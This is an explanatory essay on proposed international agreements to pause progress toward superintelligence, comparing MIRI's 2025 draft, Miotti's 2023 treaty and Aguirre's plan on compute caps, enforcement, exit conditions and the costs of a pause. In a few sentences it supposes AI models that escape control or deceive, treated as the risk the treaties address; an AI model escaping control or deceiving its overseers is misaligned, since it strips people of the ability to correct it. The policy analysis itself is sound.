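If the United States and China wanted a pause, they would need a text to negotiate over. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI describes the numbers in the draft as guesses that negotiators would revise.

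### What MIRI's draft forbids and permits

The main limit is on compute, the number of additions and multiplications (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The last column shows how long each training run would take on 1,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 1,000 H100s |
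|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 3 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | 3 hours to 12 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 12 days |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could repeat that training run. People could keep using existing models, however large, but companies could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train each one further. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests.

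Under MIRI's draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. The draft uses this threshold because 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, but the United States and China could together cap yearly production.

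The rules on research are the most unusual part. States would have to restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps developers train a model across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. They would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the most dangerous work. Applied research, such as work on drugs or climate models, could continue. MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It thinks the rules are enforceable partly because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. American courts might strike the rules down, since they have never settled whether a similar secrecy rule for nuclear research is constitutional.

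One of the draft's assumptions already looks out of date. MIRI concentrated on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, Claude was doing most of the work in about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. A pause signed now would probably also have to limit what companies do with the models they already have, which MIRI expects would require more invasive controls.

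### Who would enforce it?

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. The council could approve inspections at short notice, call for sanctions or require a state to give up AI hardware. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

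This would work better against third countries than between the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, so China could veto a short-notice inspection of a Chinese data centre, and the United States could veto one in Texas. Either could still gather its own intelligence and strike without the council's approval, because the council reviews an attack only afterwards. MIRI spells out this threat because it thinks clarity makes deterrence more effective. Spelling it out would also make the treaty much harder to ratify, because an American president would have to ask the Senate to agree in advance that a Chinese strike on an American data centre might not be an act of aggression.

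A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Neither superpower seems likely to do this, and nobody could easily force one to.

### Six stages, and the missing political will

MIRI offers one possible path to the agreement:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start research on verification.
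2. They set up secure channels between officials and notify each other before major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, including control, misuse and unemployment.
6. They put the solutions into practice and build superintelligence safely.

No training has to stop until the fourth stage. By December 2026 the two countries had agreed to set up an incident channel, which resembles part of the second stage, but they had not publicly promised to give notice of training runs.

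MIRI attributes the lack of political will to neither government being worried enough in mid-2025. It believes that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. This probably overestimates how much information would persuade leaders. Trump has heard the warnings and dismissed them, and a leader who takes them seriously may still think the chance is far below 10%. MIRI also acknowledges in its draft that the agreement would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A well-informed president could object to all of these.

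### One model, year by year

Suppose a company wants to train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3, and that this takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the day the agreement takes effect. The run is three times the limit, so it is not allowed.

MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued, the same model would need 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, which is exactly at the limit, so training it would no longer be banned. The company could then apply by submitting its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They could refuse, because the new methods that made the model cheaper to train would probably not be on the list of approved techniques. If they agreed, the technical body could still pause the run if the model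 showed worrying abilities.

The table covers the same model over six years. The last column shows how long the run would take on 16 H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored site.

| Years after the start | Compute needed | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned | 6 years |
| 1 | 1 × 10²⁴ | Needs approval | 2 years |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10²³ | Needs approval | 8 months |
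| 3 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Needs approval | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10²² | Needs approval | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10²² | Needs approval | 9 days |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | 3 days |

The agreement would become hard to enforce well before the run became legal. By the third year, a violator could train the model in 12 weeks on unmonitored chips.

DeepSeek-V3 is not dangerous by the standards of this debate. But suppose the first dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, a thousand times the limit. At the same rate of progress, the compute needed to train it would fall below the ban's limit in a little over six years, and training it would need no approval after about ten and a half. A fixed threshold therefore can't sustain a pause for decades.

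Governments could lower the threshold to keep pace. After ten years it would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 can do in five hours. By then, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

This is why the agreement restricts research. If the restrictions slowed progress so that the compute needed fell by only a fifth each year, the 10²⁷ model would stay above the ban's threshold for about 31 years. Progress might slow somewhat even without the restrictions, because the historical rate comes from a period when researchers could experiment on ever larger clusters. But progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the compute needed by about seven times on its own, according to an estimate MIRI cites.

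### An earlier treaty and a looser cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same 10²⁴ limit two years before MIRI did. Anthony Aguirre has proposed a limit a thousand times higher, as part of a plan to keep AI as a tool that people control.

| | MIRI's draft (2025) | Miotti's draft (2023) | Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
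| Compute limit | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Existing models above the limit | May keep running | Banned | He set the limit above every model then trained |
| Speed of running models | No general limit | No limit | 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Research | Restricted | No general limit | No general limit |
| Who can raise the limit | The United States and China together | A new international agency | The governments that impose it |

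Miotti would ban possessing and using models above the limit, as well as developing them. In 2023 this would have affected very few models. By mid-2025, according to MIRI, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments that signed the same text today would have to shut down many of the chatbots people use and find a way to stop people from running downloaded copies on their own computers.

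Miotti's draft would require governments to review the compute limit at least once a year, because better algorithms will reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. Without restrictions on research, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. The treaty would also take effect after only two countries had ratified it, so two states with no AI developers could bring it into force without stopping any training runs.

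Aguirre can set a higher cap because he doesn't rely on compute limits alone. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, so they would owe damages even without proof of negligence. Developers would also need licences, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. His limit on computing speed would restrain connected groups of AI agents that are already running, which would partly fill the gap in MIRI's draft. But that limit is generous, equal to the output of roughly 100,000 H100s, which could run a very large group of automated researchers.

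The better approach depends mainly on how close current methods are to producing an uncontrollable model. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could escape control, Aguirre's cap would allow it from the start. If it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train a model that could escape control, MIRI's limit would prohibit a huge amount of harmless work.

### What earlier treaties say about ending

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July, reviewed earlier agreements on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them states which achievement would bring it to an end. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early:

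- START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years, and the parties could extend it by five.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002.
- The Paris Agreement on climate change lets a country leave with a year's notice and no reason. The United States has used this clause twice.

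These are imperfect models for an AI pause, because most supporters of a pause hope to build the technology later. Nobody expects biological weapons to become safe, so a ban on them doesn't need conditions for ending it.

### How good are the possible exit conditions?

Finke judges exit conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy.** The condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies or campaigners try to manipulate it.
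2. **Sovereignty.** A state that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
3. **Verifiability.** Everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. **Precedent.** Similar conditions have worked before.

The grades below are Finke's, and a high grade is always good.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
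| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new organization writes the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

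Some of these grades are debatable. For example, medium seems a generous grade for the accuracy of a year without incidents as a test. Such a year would show that the permitted models were fairly safe, but little about the much stronger ones that developers want to build next. Finke also points out that someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

As a condition for ending a pause, progress in safety rates highest for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. If governments had relied on the first result, they would have ended the pause while the safeguard could still be broken.

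A pause also makes some of the evidence harder to collect, because researchers can't study a system that nobody is allowed to build. Amodei objected to a pause on similar grounds in 2023. The problem is smaller now that researchers can study deception and autonomous action in existing models, and MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety tests. But someone would eventually have to approve a larger model without complete proof that it was safe.

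### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a pause of five years. During that time a new organization would draft conditions for raising the compute limit, and the signatories would then have to accept them. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A state could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to build.

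Finke's plan borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding limits to a later agreement. Finke reverses the order: the limits come first, and the signatories work out later how to relax them. This suits a technology that could become dangerous while governments are still studying it.

The main weakness is that an extension needs the signatories' agreement, so a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the pause lapse. MIRI's draft has the opposite problem. It has no end date, and both the United States and China must consent to loosening it, so the more cautious of the two could keep it in force indefinitely. Whether a pause ends or continues by default may matter more than how its conditions are worded.

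### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence would end its prohibition only once there was both scientific consensus and public support. Scientific consensus fits Finke's category of progress in safety and preparedness. Such a consensus could be accurate, but the statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how many could disagree. A panel could settle this by voting, for instance with a three-quarters majority, but governments would then argue over who sat on it, much as they would over the condition itself.

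Finke's list has no item for public support. Public support would show whether people accept the danger that remains, though it would be a poor measure of the danger itself, because most people can't judge whether a safety technique works. Even if scientists agreed that a system had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the public would still have to decide whether that was low enough.

A requirement for public consent before ending a pause would be difficult to apply. A referendum is easy to verify in Switzerland, but outsiders can't easily check what the Chinese public thinks. Signatories could let each country decide how to obtain its public's consent, as long as it published the method before the pause began. A government that wanted to resume might choose an easy method, so the scientific condition should also have to be met.

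MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project, but not public support. Under Miotti's proposal, an international agency would need "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely. Both proposals leave more of the decision to experts and officials than the statement does.

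### What would people lose during a long pause?

The most serious harm from a pause would be the delay of AI's benefits, especially in medicine, and this harm would grow with the length of the pause. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a rough estimate is that a five-year delay would result in about 31 million deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a five-year pause would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

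| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Reduction needed to justify 5 years | Reduction needed to justify 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4 points | 2.3 points |
| One half | 1.9 points | 11 points |

On these figures, someone who expects AI to halve deaths and puts the chance of extinction at 10% should reject a 30-year pause, even if it eliminated the risk. The same person could reasonably support a five-year pause. Counting future generations would considerably strengthen the case for a long pause, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits.

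Aguirre replies that specialized AI tools could provide nearly all the benefits without AGI. This is plausible for drug discovery, where such tools already help scientists. His argument is more convincing under his own cap than under MIRI's, which would allow large new models, even medical ones, only by exception.

A long pause would also give governments new powers to track chips and question researchers. MIRI argues that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison is fair if the alternative to a pause is superintelligence, but if AI progress would have stalled anyway, people would have accepted the surveillance without any benefit.

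### Would development jump when the pause ended?

Chips would pile up during a pause if factories kept making them. If the world's stock doubled every year of a five-year pause, developers would have 32 times as many chips at the end. If algorithms also kept improving at their past rate, developers could get 243 times as much out of each chip. The first training runs after the pause could then be equivalent to runs almost 8,000 times as large as those before it, leaving society very little time to adjust.

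A supporter of the pause could correctly reply that the chips would have existed anyway, so a jump would mostly bring the world to where it would have been without a pause. But several years of change might then arrive in a few months, when safety researchers would most want to proceed slowly. MIRI's draft would reduce the jump by restricting research and letting the two leading governments cap chip production. Finke would raise the compute limit in stages. If the limit tripled every six months, it would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ in a little over three years, and a licensing system could take over during that time.

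Raising the limit gradually works only if the agreement lasts until the final increase. If a signatory withdrew in the fourth year, its rivals might feel they had to use all their chips at once. Developers could also prepare for a known end date by building data centres and planning their largest training runs, so inspections would have to continue until the limit had finished rising.

### Could a pause become permanent?

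Opponents' worry that a pause would never end applies to exit conditions as well as to licensing. MIRI's draft has no end date, and a cautious panel would get more blame for an approval that led to disaster than for delaying a cure. Finke acknowledges that someone might spend heavily to keep the limits in place after AI had become safe to build.

MIRI argues that a pause designed to last a long time could still end early, since world leaders could lift it if the problem turned out to be easier than expected. Both leading governments would have to agree that it was easier. Judging by past arms control treaties, a pause might be more likely to collapse too early than to last too long. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date and lasted 30 years, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 31.

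Signatories could reduce both dangers by agreeing that, if they had not settled on exit conditions after five years, the compute limit would triple each year instead of disappearing or staying where it was. A cautious government could then slow development but not block it forever, and an eager one would gain little by refusing to negotiate. The limit would reach 10²⁷ FLOP a little more than 11 years after the pause began. A government that expects a model trained with that much compute to be uncontrollable would still have good reason to refuse these terms, because the limit would reach that level whether or not anyone had learned to control such a model.
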